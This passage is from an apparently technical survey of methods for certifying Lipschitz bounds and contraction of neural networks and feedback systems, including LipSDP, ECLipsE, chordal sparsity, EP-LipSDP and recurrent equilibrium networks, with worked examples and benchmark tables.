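| 5, 64 | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
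| 8, 32 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 18, 128 | 536.04 | 24,271 | not computed | 74,167 |

In the first three networks, the two-ReLU rewriting gives a larger bound than the norm product, even though the norm product uses only the fact that MaxMin has Lipschitz constant 1. The group constraint gives the smallest bound in every row. For the smallest network, Pauli and colleagues could try all orderings of the pairs, which gave 22.02, so the group constraint's bound was at most 2.6% above the best bound that ignores biases. For the deepest network, the group constraint's bound is 45 times the largest sampled gradient, though that gradient may be well below the true Lipschitz constant.

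To save time, they set $\nu$ and $\tau$ to zero and report that this did not change the results in preliminary tests. Their results for the maximum norm raise some doubt about that. On two networks with one hidden layer, the two-ReLU rewriting gave slightly smaller bounds than the group constraint: 870.8 against 885.89 with 64 neurons, and 1,033.1 against 1,058.8 with 128. With all its weights, the group constraint should never give a larger bound, because any certificate from the two-ReLU rewriting also yields one from the single-ReLU form, which uses the same two facts as the group constraint. The omitted weights therefore probably caused the difference, although solver error could also have contributed.

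## Compute the certificate for deep and wide networks

The LipSDP condition is a single matrix inequality, and the matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. General-purpose solvers can handle a few thousand rows. For larger networks, we must either split the inequality into smaller ones or use a method that never stores the whole matrix. Some of these methods give the same bound as the full semidefinite program, and others run faster but give a looser bound.

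### What makes the program expensive

According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), solving an LMI with $B$ unknowns and an $A \times A$ matrix takes time proportional to $A^3 + A^2B^2$. For a network with $\ell$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each, the LipSDP-Neuron LMI has about $\ell m$ unknowns and a matrix with about $\ell m$ rows, so the time grows as $\ell^4m^4$, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 16.

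In the first timings, published by Fazlyab and colleagues in 2019, computing the certificate for a network with one hidden layer took 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000. LipSDP-Layer has only two unknowns for such a network but still took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons, so the size of the matrix accounted for much of the time.

Memory runs out too. With 50,000 hidden neurons, a single copy of the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. If the solver stores the zeros, that copy takes 20 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes of memory in the computer that Fazlyab and colleagues used.

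### Splitting the network

They nevertheless reported a bound for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, computed in 708 seconds. They split the network into parts of five layers, bounded each part separately and multiplied the bounds. The product is a valid bound for the whole network, and several computers can work on the parts at once.

Multiplying the parts' bounds has the same weakness as multiplying the layers' norms. For example, we can cut the network $|x| = \max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ just after the activations. The first part maps $x$ to the two neurons' outputs, and LipSDP bounds its Lipschitz constant by $\sqrt2$. The second part adds the outputs and has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$. The product is 2, whereas LipSDP on the whole network gives the exact value, 1.

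Such losses compound, so if each of the 99 joins in the 500-layer network made the bound 5% larger, the final bound would be about 125 times as large.

### Chordal sparsity

The LipSDP matrix of a feed-forward network is block-tridiagonal, so most of its entries are zero. Such a matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices that each involve only two neighbouring layers and have no positive eigenvalue. This follows from a theorem about sparse matrices that applies to every chordal sparsity pattern, meaning one where any cycle of four or more linked variables also has a link between two variables that are not next to each other in the cycle.

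The earlier certificate for $|x|$ followed by another ReLU is such a sum. Its quadratic form was

$$-(a-b_1+b_2)^2 - (b_1+b_2-c)^2 .$$

The first square involves only the input and the first hidden layer, and the second involves only the two hidden layers.

In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used this idea to replace the large inequality with an equivalent set of small ones. For a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, one matrix with about 10,000 rows becomes roughly 100 matrices with 200 rows each. They found the new program much faster than LipSDP on deep networks, with no loss of accuracy.

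Their program also has a setting, $\tau$, that controls how many pairs of neurons it couples. Xu and Sivaranjani point out that only $\tau = 0$ is valid, for the same reason that LipSDP-Network is invalid. The tighter bounds that Xue and colleagues obtained by adjusting $\tau$ are therefore not certificates.

The small inequalities share unknowns, so the solver must still solve them together, and memory use grows with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) compares a full program with a chordal one for networks with 50 neurons per layer inside a feedback loop. The two programs gave identical bounds for 20, 40 and 60 layers, and both ran out of memory at 80. Width is also a limit, because each small matrix is still as large as two layers combined.

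Networks that sort their activations, such as those with MaxMin or GroupSort, allow a simpler split. If the constraint contains only the terms that compare squared sizes, the off-diagonal blocks vanish, and Pauli and colleagues obtain one inequality per layer:

$$W_0^\top T_0W_0 \preceq \rho I, \qquad W_k^\top T_kW_k \preceq T_{k-1}, \qquad W_\ell^\top W_\ell \preceq T_{\ell-1} .$$

### One layer at a time

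ECLipsE goes further and solves for one layer's multiplier at a time. Like the chain of weighted distances described earlier, it relies on successive Schur complements. With the multipliers rescaled to $\Lambda_k = T_k/\rho$, the unknown $\rho$ appears only in the last block of the matrix, so we can eliminate the earlier blocks before knowing it. For two hidden layers, this gives

$$G_1 = 2\Lambda_0-\Lambda_0W_0W_0^\top\Lambda_0, \qquad G_2 = 2\Lambda_1-\Lambda_1W_1G_1^{-1}W_1^\top\Lambda_1 .$$

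If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are positive definite, the remaining condition is $\rho\,G_2 \succeq W_2^\top W_2$. The smallest $\rho$ that satisfies it is the largest eigenvalue of $W_2G_2^{-1}W_2^\top$. No matrix in this calculation is larger than a layer, and for given multipliers it yields the same $\rho$ as the full inequality.

The loss comes from choosing the multipliers in sequence. Let $F_0 = W_0W_0^\top$ and, for later layers, $F_k = W_kG_k^{-1}W_k^\top$. The largest eigenvalue of $F_k$, written $\lVert F_k\rVert$, is a squared Lipschitz bound for the network cut just before the next layer's activations. ECLipsE chooses each $\Lambda_k$ by solving a small semidefinite program that minimizes $\lVert F_{k+1}\rVert$, then fixes it before choosing the next multiplier. This is the same as LipSDP-Neuron when there is one hidden layer, but with more layers, the best choice for the next layer may not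 be the best for the final output.

The norm product can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with two separate branches. Let $W_0 = I$, $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1,10)$, without biases. Each output depends on one input and changes at most 10 times as fast, so the Lipschitz constant is 10, but the norm product is 100. LipSDP-Neuron returns the exact value, for instance with $\Lambda_0 = I$ and $\Lambda_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$.

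When ECLipsE chooses $\Lambda_0$, the worst direction for the next layer lies in the first branch, because that branch has a factor of 10. This fixes the first neuron's weight at 1 but allows the second neuron any weight between about 0.005 and 1.995. All these weights are equally good for the next layer, but the final bound can range from 10 to 100. Interior-point solvers tend to return a value from the middle of such a range, and a weight of 1 would give the exact bound.

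### Multipliers from a formula

ECLipsE-Fast does without a solver. It gives all neurons in a layer the same weight, $1/\lVert F_k\rVert$, so that

$$G_{k+1} = \frac{2}{\lVert F_k\rVert}\,I - \frac{1}{\lVert F_k\rVert^2}\,F_k \;\succeq\; \frac{1}{\lVert F_k\rVert}\,I .$$

Therefore, $\lVert F_{k+1}\rVert \le \lVert W_{k+1}\rVert^2\lVert F_k\rVert$. Since $\lVert F_0\rVert = \lVert W_0\rVert^2$, the bound never exceeds the norm product. In the two-branch network, however, the bound is 70.9 because both neurons in the second layer must share the weight 0.01.

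Syed and Hu observe that the recursion works for any positive diagonal $\Lambda_k$ with $\Lambda_k^{-1} \succ \tfrac12F_k$. They propose several formulas that satisfy this condition. ECLipsE-SN multiplies the weight used by ECLipsE-Fast by a constant $c$ between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC gives neuron $i$ its own weight,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{c}{\sum_j |(F_k)_{ij}|},$$

which is valid because no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds its largest absolute row sum, and a similar argument covers unequal rows. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the matrix before taking the row sums. ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of $F_k$ separately. With $c = 1$, ECLipsE-GC gives the exact bound of 10 for the two-branch network. ECLipsE-Shift fails there, because its formula makes $G_1$ zero whenever $F_0$ is diagonal.

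The best formula depends on the network. On an MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave a bound of 18.79 and ECLipsE-Shift gave 17.32. With 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC gave 21.38, which was worse than ECLipsE-Fast's 19.92, but on random networks with 100 layers ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bound of the five formulas. Every formula gives a valid bound and takes little computation, so Syed and Hu recommend computing them all and keeping the smallest.

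### Turning the inequality into a penalty

In 2024, Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced EP-LipSDP, which keeps all the multipliers free but removes the matrix inequality. Wang, Seiler and colleagues describe it as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound as LipSDP. First-order methods, which use only gradients, can solve such a problem with far less memory than a standard solver.

A simple penalty shows how this is possible. For any $\rho$ and any non-negative multipliers, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix $M$, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. For two actual runs of the network the slope constraints hold, so

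$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 - \rho\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2 \;\le\; \Delta\mathbf{x}^\top M\Delta\mathbf{x} \;\le\; \varepsilon\big(\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2+\dots+\lVert\Delta x_\ell\rVert^2\big) .$$

The norm product of the first $k$ layers, $p_k = \lVert W_{k-1}\rVert\cdots\lVert W_0\rVert$, limits $\lVert\Delta x_k\rVert$ to $p_k\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert$. Hence

$$\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \le (\rho + C\varepsilon)\,\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2, \qquad C = 1+p_1^2+\dots+p_\ell^2 .$$

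Thus $\rho+C\varepsilon$ is a valid squared bound even where the matrix inequality fails. Its minimum equals LipSDP's. LipSDP's solutions have $\varepsilon = 0$, so the minimum is at most LipSDP's. The norm bounds follow from the slope constraints, so suitably larger multipliers satisfy the LipSDP inequality with $\rho+C\varepsilon$ in place of $\rho$, which means the minimum is also at least LipSDP's.

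To lower $\varepsilon$, the method computes the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue and treats it as a fictitious set of changes. If a neuron's pre-activation changes by $p$ and its output by $q$ in this vector, the eigenvalue's derivative with respect to the weight on that neuron's constraint is $2q(p-q)$. This is negative exactly when the changes violate the neuron's slope constraint, so the method increases the weights of the violated constraints. Each step only multiplies vectors by the network's weight matrices. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, these matrices hold about a million numbers, compared with 100 million in the full matrix.

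LipDiff, the first-order algorithm that solves EP-LipSDP, can converge slowly or incompletely. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, its bound for a network with 50 layers of 40 neurons was 2.6 million times the norm product. LipSDP's optimum never exceeds the norm product, so the minimisation was far from finished. But in the 2026 tests of Wang, Seiler and colleagues, EP-LipSDP solved with LipDiff led to tighter bounds than ECLipsE in every case that both could handle. Better settings may explain the difference, since Hu worked on both the 2024 method and the 2026 comparison.

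### Convolutional networks

A convolution might take a signal with 1,000 positions and 16 channels and compute 16 new channels from three neighbouring positions. Written as an ordinary weight matrix, this layer alone would need an inequality with 32,000 rows.

Pauli and colleagues avoid this with the dynamical system mentioned earlier, which here moves along the signal. For the example, let $u_i$ be the input at position $i$, $v_i$ the pre-activations and $w_i$ the outputs. The state $s_i$ holds the inputs at the two previous positions. Now ask for a matrix $P \succeq 0$ and a diagonal, non-negative $T$ such that, at any position,

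$$\Delta s_{i+1}^\top P\Delta s_{i+1} + \Delta w_i^\top Q\,\Delta w_i + 2\Delta w_i^\top T(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i) \;\le\; \Delta s_i^\top P\Delta s_i + \Delta u_i^\top R\,\Delta u_i .$$

When we add this inequality over all positions, the terms with $P$ cancel except at the ends. The slope terms are non-negative, so what remains is

$$\sum_i \Delta w_i^\top Q\,\Delta w_i \le \sum_i \Delta u_i^\top R\,\Delta u_i .$$

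The inequality has only 64 rows: 32 for the state, 16 for the input and 16 for the output.

The matrix $Q$ summarises all the information about the earlier layers that is needed for the next layer, and it becomes that layer's $R$. Solving a long problem by passing such a summary from stage to stage is called dynamic programming. For images, the system needs one state that moves along the rows and another along the columns.

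The bound covers signals of every length because the same matrices are used at every position, so it may be larger than the constant for a short signal, where the edges matter more. In *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, Sulehman and Mu (2024) partitioned the convolutions instead. At the time, they knew of no acceleration that worked for networks both deep and wide.

### Reported bounds and times

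The table gives each bound as a fraction of the network's norm product. Rows with the same letter are for the same network. Networks A to D have random weights, and their layer counts include the output layer. E and F are the 2019 timings from Fazlyab and colleagues, who used a different computer and gave no comparable bounds with them.

| Network | Method | Bound / norm product | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
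| A: 50 layers of 40 | LipSDP-Neuron | 0.525 | 499 s |
| A | ECLipsE | 0.527 | 28 s |
| A | LipSDP-Layer | 0.730 | 216 s |
| A | ECLipsE-Fast | 0.735 | 0.04 s |
| A | LipDiff | 2,635,000 | 34 s, on two GPUs |
| B: 100 layers of 100 | ECLipsE | 0.606 | 189 s |
| B | ECLipsE-GC | 0.710 | not stated |
| B | ECLipsE-Fast | 0.783 | 0.19 s |
| C: 50 layers of 200 | ECLipsE | 0.773 | 1,387 s |
| C | LipSDP-Neuron, in parts | 0.785 | 1,378 s |
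| C | ECLipsE-Fast | 0.884 | 0.58 s |
| C | LipSDP-Layer, in parts | 0.888 | 210 s |
| D: 50 layers of 1,000 | ECLipsE-Fast | 0.912 | 15.6 s |
| E: 1 hidden layer of 3,000 | LipSDP-Neuron | – | 735 s |
| F: 500 hidden layers of 100 | LipSDP-Neuron, in parts | – | 708 s |

The ECLipsE-GC result comes from Syed and Hu, who generated their networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's code. Their ECLipsE-Fast bound for network B matches the original, so they almost certainly used the same network.

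On network A, ECLipsE's bound is within 0.3% of LipSDP-Neuron's and takes about one eighteenth of the time to compute. The bounds may not be this close in general, since networks A to D have four inputs and one output. Solving layer by layer loosened the bound much more in some of the earlier tests of ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the local version of ECLipsE.

Width is still harder to handle than depth. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate ECLipsE's complexity as $\ell m^4$, although they also write that its time grows linearly with the number of neurons per layer. Their measurements for 50 layers support the $\ell m^4$ estimate. Doubling the width from 100 to 200 neurons raised the time from 102 to 1,387 seconds, and with 300 neurons ECLipsE did not finish in half an hour. ECLipsE-Fast, whose complexity is $\ell m^3$, handles 1,000 neurons easily, but at that width its bound is only 9% below the norm product.

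The largest network reported by September 2026 appears to be from Wang, Seiler and colleagues. It has 5,000 layers of 50 neurons each, or 250,000 in total. They used closed-form multipliers to certify a feedback loop that contains it, on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. On the same network, ECLipsE took more than an hour and EP-LipSDP ran out of memory.

### Checking the result

A solver stops when the inequality holds to within some tolerance, so the multipliers it returns may not satisfy it exactly. To check them, one can set any slightly negative multipliers to zero and compute the matrices $G_k$ from the result. Syed and Hu prove that, for any nonnegative multipliers, if every $G_k$ is positive definite, then the largest eigenvalue of $W_\ell G_\ell^{-1}W_\ell^\top$ is a valid squared bound.

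An unfinished minimisation is therefore still useful. For $|x|$ with the multiplier $T = tI$, the optimum is $t = 1$. A solver that stopped at $t = 1.5$ would give $\rho = 1.5$ and a bound of 1.22, which is too large but valid.

If the inequality fails slightly, the penalty formula can correct the bound. Suppose a solver returns $t = \rho = 0.999$ for $|x|$, which would give a false Lipschitz bound of 0.9995. Recomputing the largest eigenvalue of $M$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.002$. The first weight matrix has norm $\sqrt2$, so $C = 1+2 = 3$. Then $\rho+C\varepsilon = 1.005$ is a valid squared bound, and the corrected Lipschitz bound is 1.0025. Increasing $\rho$ in the matrix would not help, because this eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which the input does not change.

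In deep networks, $C$ can be so large that even a tiny violation ruins the bound. In that case, it is better to solve the program again with a margin, requiring all eigenvalues of $M$ to lie below a small negative number.

The eigenvalue calculation has rounding errors of its own. Where a proof is needed, one can choose a small $\delta > 0$ and compute an approximate Cholesky factor $K$, a triangular matrix with $KK^\top \approx \delta I - M$. Let $R = \delta I - M - KK^\top$ be the error. The product $KK^\top$ never has a negative eigenvalue, however inaccurate $K$ is, so

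$$M = \delta I - KK^\top - R \;\preceq\; (\delta+\lVert R\rVert)\,I .$$

The largest absolute row sum of $R$ is an upper bound on $\lVert R\rVert$. Interval arithmetic computes this bound rigorously by replacing every number with a lower and an upper limit and rounding outwards. The resulting $\delta+\lVert R\rVert$ can replace $\varepsilon$ in the penalty formula if interval arithmetic also gives an upper limit for $C$.

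For small networks, exact arithmetic is an alternative. The stored weights and multipliers are exact fractions, so Gaussian elimination with fractions can decide whether $M \preceq 0$ without rounding. The fractions grow longer at every step, which makes this slow for large matrices.

Known relations between bounds can also reveal mistakes. Xu and Sivaranjani call CPLip, an earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet, the most accurate on small networks. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, they report 0.469 for CPLip and 0.856 for LipSDP-Neuron, a ratio of 1.83. But for networks with one hidden layer and one output, LipSDP-Neuron is at most 1.253 times the smallest bound valid for all biases. CPLip also ignores the biases, so the two numbers cannot both be right. ECLipsE, which should equal LipSDP-Neuron here, also gives 0.856, so the CPLip value is probably too low to be a valid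 bound.

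## Certify that two trajectories stay close

A recurrent network or a feedback loop reuses its own state at every step, so small differences can accumulate. If each step can increase a difference by up to 1%, 500 steps can increase it about 145-fold. A single-step bound just above 1 is therefore almost useless for limiting the difference after many steps. A slightly loose bound matters less in a feed-forward network, where it only shrinks the safe radius a little.

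### One inequality for every step

Consider a system with one state and one neuron,

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t - 0.9\,\phi(x_t) + u_t ,$$

where the slopes of $\phi$ lie in $[0,1]$. Run it from two initial states with the same inputs. Let $a$ be the difference between the two states at some step and $b$ the difference between the two values of $\phi$. The inputs cancel, so the next difference is $0.5a-0.9b$. Adding the absolute gains gives a factor of $0.5+0.9 = 1.4$, which proves nothing about convergence.

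That estimate ignores the fact that $b$ has the same sign as $a$, so the two terms partly cancel. To use this fact, measure the difference between the states by $V(\Delta x) = \Delta x^\top P\Delta x$, with $P$ positive definite, and add the slope constraint $2\lambda\,b(a-b) \ge 0$ to the change in $V$ over one step. Here $P = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.45$ are enough:

$$(0.5a-0.9b)^2 + 0.9\,b(a-b) = 0.25a^2 - 0.09b^2 \;\le\; 0.25a^2 .$$

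The added term is non-negative, so the squared difference falls to at most a quarter of its previous value at each step. The contraction factor is therefore 0.5, and after ten steps the two states are at least 1,024 times closer. No smaller factor is valid for a ReLU, because the difference exactly halves whenever both states are negative.

For a recurrent network with many neurons, let the states and neuron outputs differ by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$, with

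$$\Delta x_{t+1} = A\Delta x_t + B\Delta w_t, \qquad \Delta v_t = C\Delta x_t .$$

The same argument then requires

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top PA-\kappa^2P & A^\top PB + C^\top T \\ B^\top PA + TC & B^\top PB-2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

For a fixed $\kappa$ this is an LMI in $P$ and the diagonal multiplier $T$, and bisection finds the smallest $\kappa$ that works. If $\kappa < 1$, repeating the one-step inequality gives

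$$\lVert\Delta x_t\rVert \le K\kappa^t\,\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert ,$$

where $K$ is the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $P$. The factor $K$ allows for temporary growth in the Euclidean distance. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, use this exponential bound as their definition of contraction. They point out that bounded states are not enough for it. A recurrent network with sigmoid activations always has bounded outputs, but its trajectories can still be chaotic, with tiny initial differences growing quickly.

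The certificate can also fail for a system that does contract. For example, $x_{t+1} = 0.6\big(\max(0,x_t)-\max(0,-x_t)\big)$ contracts because it equals $0.6\,x_t$. But the earlier bound of 2 for the identity network becomes 1.2, so the certificate allows differences to grow. If each neuron has a bias of 1, differences do grow between states in $[-1, 1]$, and the system has stable equilibria at $-1.5$ and $1.5$. A certificate that ignores biases must hold for both systems, so it cannot prove contraction for either.

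### When the inputs differ

Two trajectories with different inputs need not converge, but we can bound how far apart the inputs drive them. Let $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$ be the differences in the inputs and outputs. Suppose that at every step

$$V(\Delta x_{t+1}) - V(\Delta x_t) + \lVert\Delta y_t\rVert^2 - \gamma^2\lVert\Delta u_t\rVert^2 + 2\Delta w_t^\top T(\Delta v_t-\Delta w_t) \;\le\; 0 .$$

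The slope term is non-negative, so we can drop it. When we add the inequality over time, each $V(\Delta x_t)$ cancels against the one from the next step, except at the two ends. Since the final $V$ is also non-negative,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}\lVert\Delta y_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2\sum_{t=0}^{N}\lVert\Delta u_t\rVert^2 + V(\Delta x_0) \quad\text{for every } N .$$

The number $\gamma$ bounds the incremental gain. If the initial states are equal, $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound for the map from input sequences to output sequences. Control theorists call the one-step condition an incremental dissipation inequality and $V$ a storage function. $V$ limits how much of an earlier input difference can still appear in later outputs.

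In the scalar example, let the output be the state, and let the inputs differ by $d$. With $V = 2a^2$, $\gamma = 2$ and the weight 1.8 on the slope constraint, the left side of the one-step inequality is

$$2(0.5a-0.9b+d)^2 - a^2 - 4d^2 + 3.6\,b(a-b) = -\tfrac12(a-2d-1.8b)^2 - 0.36b^2 ,$$

which is never positive. The certified gain of 2 is exact for a ReLU. While both states stay negative, a constant input difference of 0.1 drives them towards a difference of 0.2.

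The gain bounds a sum over time, so the bound can be loose at any single step. If the inputs differ by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the bound allows the outputs to differ by up to $2\sqrt{100}\cdot 0.1 = 2$ at a single step. The contraction factor gives a better bound here, since two states that start together never differ by more than $0.1/(1-0.5) = 0.2$.

### A neural network controller near its equilibrium

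Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to a feedback loop $x_{t+1} = Ax_t+B\pi(x_t)$ with

$$A = 1.2\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The matrix $A$ comes from a double integrator, a simple model of position and velocity, but the factor 1.2 makes the system unstable without control. A model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and applies the first planned input, must keep both states within $\pm5$ and the input within $\pm1$. A ReLU network $\pi$ with layer sizes 2–32–32–1 was trained to imitate this controller at 6,284 sampled states.

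To certify the network, they bounded its pre-activations over a square box around zero and searched for a $P$ such that $V$ never increases inside the box. The largest half-width they found by bisection was 0.669. A trajectory that starts in a corner of this box might leave it, and the slope intervals are not valid outside the box. So they took the largest ellipse of the form $x^\top Px \le \beta$ that fits inside the box. Any trajectory that starts in the ellipse stays in it because $V$ cannot increase.

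The box covers 1.8% of the area allowed by the state limits of $\pm5$, and the ellipse covers at most 1.4%. However, no controller could cover that whole area. Once the second state exceeds 2.5, even the strongest allowed input cannot stop it from growing, which rules out at least half of the allowed square.

The published result compares each trajectory only with the equilibrium at zero. The underlying theorem covers all pairs of states in the box, so the same $P$ also shows that the weighted distance between any two trajectories in the ellipse never grows. It doesn't show that the trajectories converge, because the condition requires only that $V$ not increase.

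### Feedback loops with uncertain parts

Trajectories can be compared with an equilibrium only if one exists, and biases or disturbances can move or remove it. In their 2026 paper on feedback systems, Wang and colleagues therefore compare pairs of trajectories. Their loop consists of a known linear system (the plant), a deep network, and an uncertain component, such as an imperfect actuator or a time delay.

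An integral quadratic constraint on differences describes the uncertain component. For example, suppose the gain of an actuator is wrong by up to 5%. If two commands differ by $\Delta p$ and the resulting errors differ by $\Delta q$, then $0.05^2\lVert\Delta p\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta q\rVert^2 \ge 0$ at every step. For a component with memory, the inequality may fail at individual steps as long as every running sum of its left side from the start is non-negative. The signals may also first pass through a linear filter, whose state then becomes part of $x$. Since the dissipation argument sums over time, such a constraint can enter it with a non-negative weight, like a slope constraint.

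Some integral constraints on the network's own ReLUs relate a neuron's values at different times. These constraints are valid for a single run, but they can fail when applied to the differences between two runs, for the same reason as the coupling in LipSDP-Network. Pauli and colleagues disproved that coupling in 2020 with a pair of ReLUs, which can also be a single ReLU at two different times. The slope constraint at each separate time remains valid.

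Putting all the constraints into one matrix inequality gives the least conservative test that Wang and colleagues consider, but the matrix has a row for every neuron. To reduce its size, they use the fact that the rest of the loop interacts with the network only through the network's input and output. Let $\xi$ contain the state, the uncertain component's output and the disturbance, and let $w$ be the network's output. Write $S_{\text{plant}}$ for all the terms in the one-step inequality except the network's slope constraints. The full inequality holds for some multipliers if and only if there is a symmetric matrix $Y$ such that

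$$S_{\text{plant}}(\Delta\xi,\Delta w) \;<\; \begin{bmatrix} \Delta\xi \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix}^\top Y\begin{bmatrix} \Delta\xi \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix}$$

for all non-zero vectors, and the slope constraints prove that the right side is never positive for the network. This second requirement is an incremental quadratic constraint on the whole network, with $Q_f = -Y$. Splitting the inequality in this way loses nothing.

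The classical small-gain test corresponds to $Y = \mathrm{blkdiag}(-I,\ I/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a squared Lipschitz bound for the network. The off-diagonal blocks of this $Y$ are zero, so the test ignores the direction in which the network's output changes. The test fails for the scalar example at the start of this section because a Lipschitz bound of 1 allows $b = -a$, which makes the difference grow by a factor of 1.4. A matrix $Y$ with off-diagonal entries can express the slope constraint, which is enough to prove contraction.

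Checking the network's constraint still involves every layer. Wang and colleagues fix the multipliers of all layers except the last, using one of the fast Lipschitz methods described earlier, and eliminate those layers with Schur complements. The largest remaining inequality has one row for each entry of $\xi$ and each neuron in the last two layers. For a plant with one state and a network with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, it has 104 rows instead of 250,004.

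The fixed multipliers may suit the plant poorly because the Lipschitz method computes them without taking the plant into account. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps. It first optimises the last multiplier and the parts of $Y$ that involve the output. If this does not give a certificate, it keeps those values and optimises the part of $Y$ that weights the input, then recomputes the multipliers with the new weighting. In the experiments it stopped after at most ten rounds. If the search finds no certificate, the full inequality may still have a solution.

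### How much the coupling helps

Wang and colleagues tested two artificial plants, with one and five states, and a spacecraft docking problem in which a linear controller and a neural network together steer a 12-kilogram spacecraft. The network has layer sizes 4–256–256–2 and hyperbolic tangent activations. Each thruster's gain is uncertain by 5%. The table shows certified bounds on the incremental gain from disturbances to the chosen outputs, which in the docking problem are the relative positions and velocities.

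| Test and Lipschitz method | One state, 60 layers | Five states, 60 layers | Five states, 5,000 layers | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inequality | 6.41 | 7.68 | out of memory | 1.15 |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 7.14 | 9.20 | out of memory | 1.79 |
| Reduced, EP-LipSDP | 6.46 | 7.75 | out of memory | 1.23 |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 8.11 | 10.73 | 10.29 | 2.08 |
| Reduced, ECLipsE-GC | 7.03 | 8.54 | 7.72 | 1.46 |

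For the docking problem, the reduced test gives a bound within 7% of the one from the full inequality, while the small-gain bound is 56% above it even with the better Lipschitz method. In the columns where both Lipschitz methods ran, the reduced test with the looser method also gives a smaller bound than the small-gain test with the tighter one. Keeping the coupling between the plant and the network therefore helped more than a better Lipschitz bound. But for the one-state plant with 20, 40 or 100 layers, the small-gain test with EP-LipSDP gives the smaller bound.

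The reduced test takes about as long as the small-gain test, but it shrinks the matrix much less for wide networks than for deep ones. For the docking network, the matrix only shrinks from 522 rows to 266, because one of the last two layers has 256 neurons. Wang and colleagues report no lower bounds on the true gains, so it is unknown how close the full inequality's bounds are to them.

### Trajectories that meet but do not settle

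Two trajectories can converge to each other without converging to a point. Wang and colleagues prove this with the system

$$x_{t+1} = (0.5+\beta_t)\,x_t + c ,$$

where $\beta_t$ is 0.2 at even steps and 0.1 at odd steps. The constant $c$ comes from the bias of a degenerate network with weight zero, and $\beta_t$ represents the uncertain component. The difference between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor of 0.7 or 0.6 at each step, and the full matrix inequality has a solution. For $c = 1$, however, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

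This happens because the system changes with time. If a system does not change with time, receives a constant input and contracts in a fixed weighted distance, then by the contraction mapping theorem it has exactly one equilibrium, and all its trajectories converge to it. For contracting systems that do change with time, Wang and colleagues note that if one trajectory converges, all the others converge to the same point, because they must approach that trajectory.

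They also show that the states at least remain bounded without a disturbance if the integral constraint on the uncertain component holds in a stronger form, where each term is weighted more heavily than the previous one by a fixed factor. A constraint that holds at every step, like the one for the actuator, satisfies this automatically.

### Recurrent networks that contract by construction

The methods so far analyse a finished system. If the system turns out not to contract, someone has to train it again. An alternative is to restrict training to models that contract, but the obvious parameters make this difficult. Manchester and colleagues illustrate the problem with two linear systems that have the matrices

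$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Both systems are stable, but the average of their two matrices has an eigenvalue of 1.25, so it is unstable. The set of stable matrices is therefore not convex, and a training step from one stable model toward another can end at an unstable one.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid this problem for a broad class of models called RENs:

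$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t+B_1w_t+B_2u_t+b_x, \qquad w_t = \phi(D_{11}w_t+C_1x_t+D_{12}u_t+b_v) .$$

The output $y_t$ is a linear function of $x_t$, $w_t$ and $u_t$, plus a bias. The second equation, called an equilibrium layer, has $w_t$ on both sides, so the model has to solve for it at every step. If $D_{11}$ contains the weights of an ordinary deep network just below its diagonal, the equation reproduces that network layer by layer. RENs also include all stable linear systems.

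An equilibrium layer may have no solution or several. For one ReLU with $D_{11} = 2$, the equation $w = \max(0,2w-1)$ has the solutions 0 and 1, while $w = \max(0,2w+1)$ has none. A unique solution exists if some positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ satisfies

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^\top\Lambda \succ 0 ,$$

where $\succ 0$ means positive definite. Uniqueness follows from the slope constraints. If two solutions differed by $\Delta w$, the constraints would require $\Delta w^\top\Lambda(D_{11}\Delta w-\Delta w) \ge 0$, but the matrix condition makes this expression negative unless $\Delta w = 0$.

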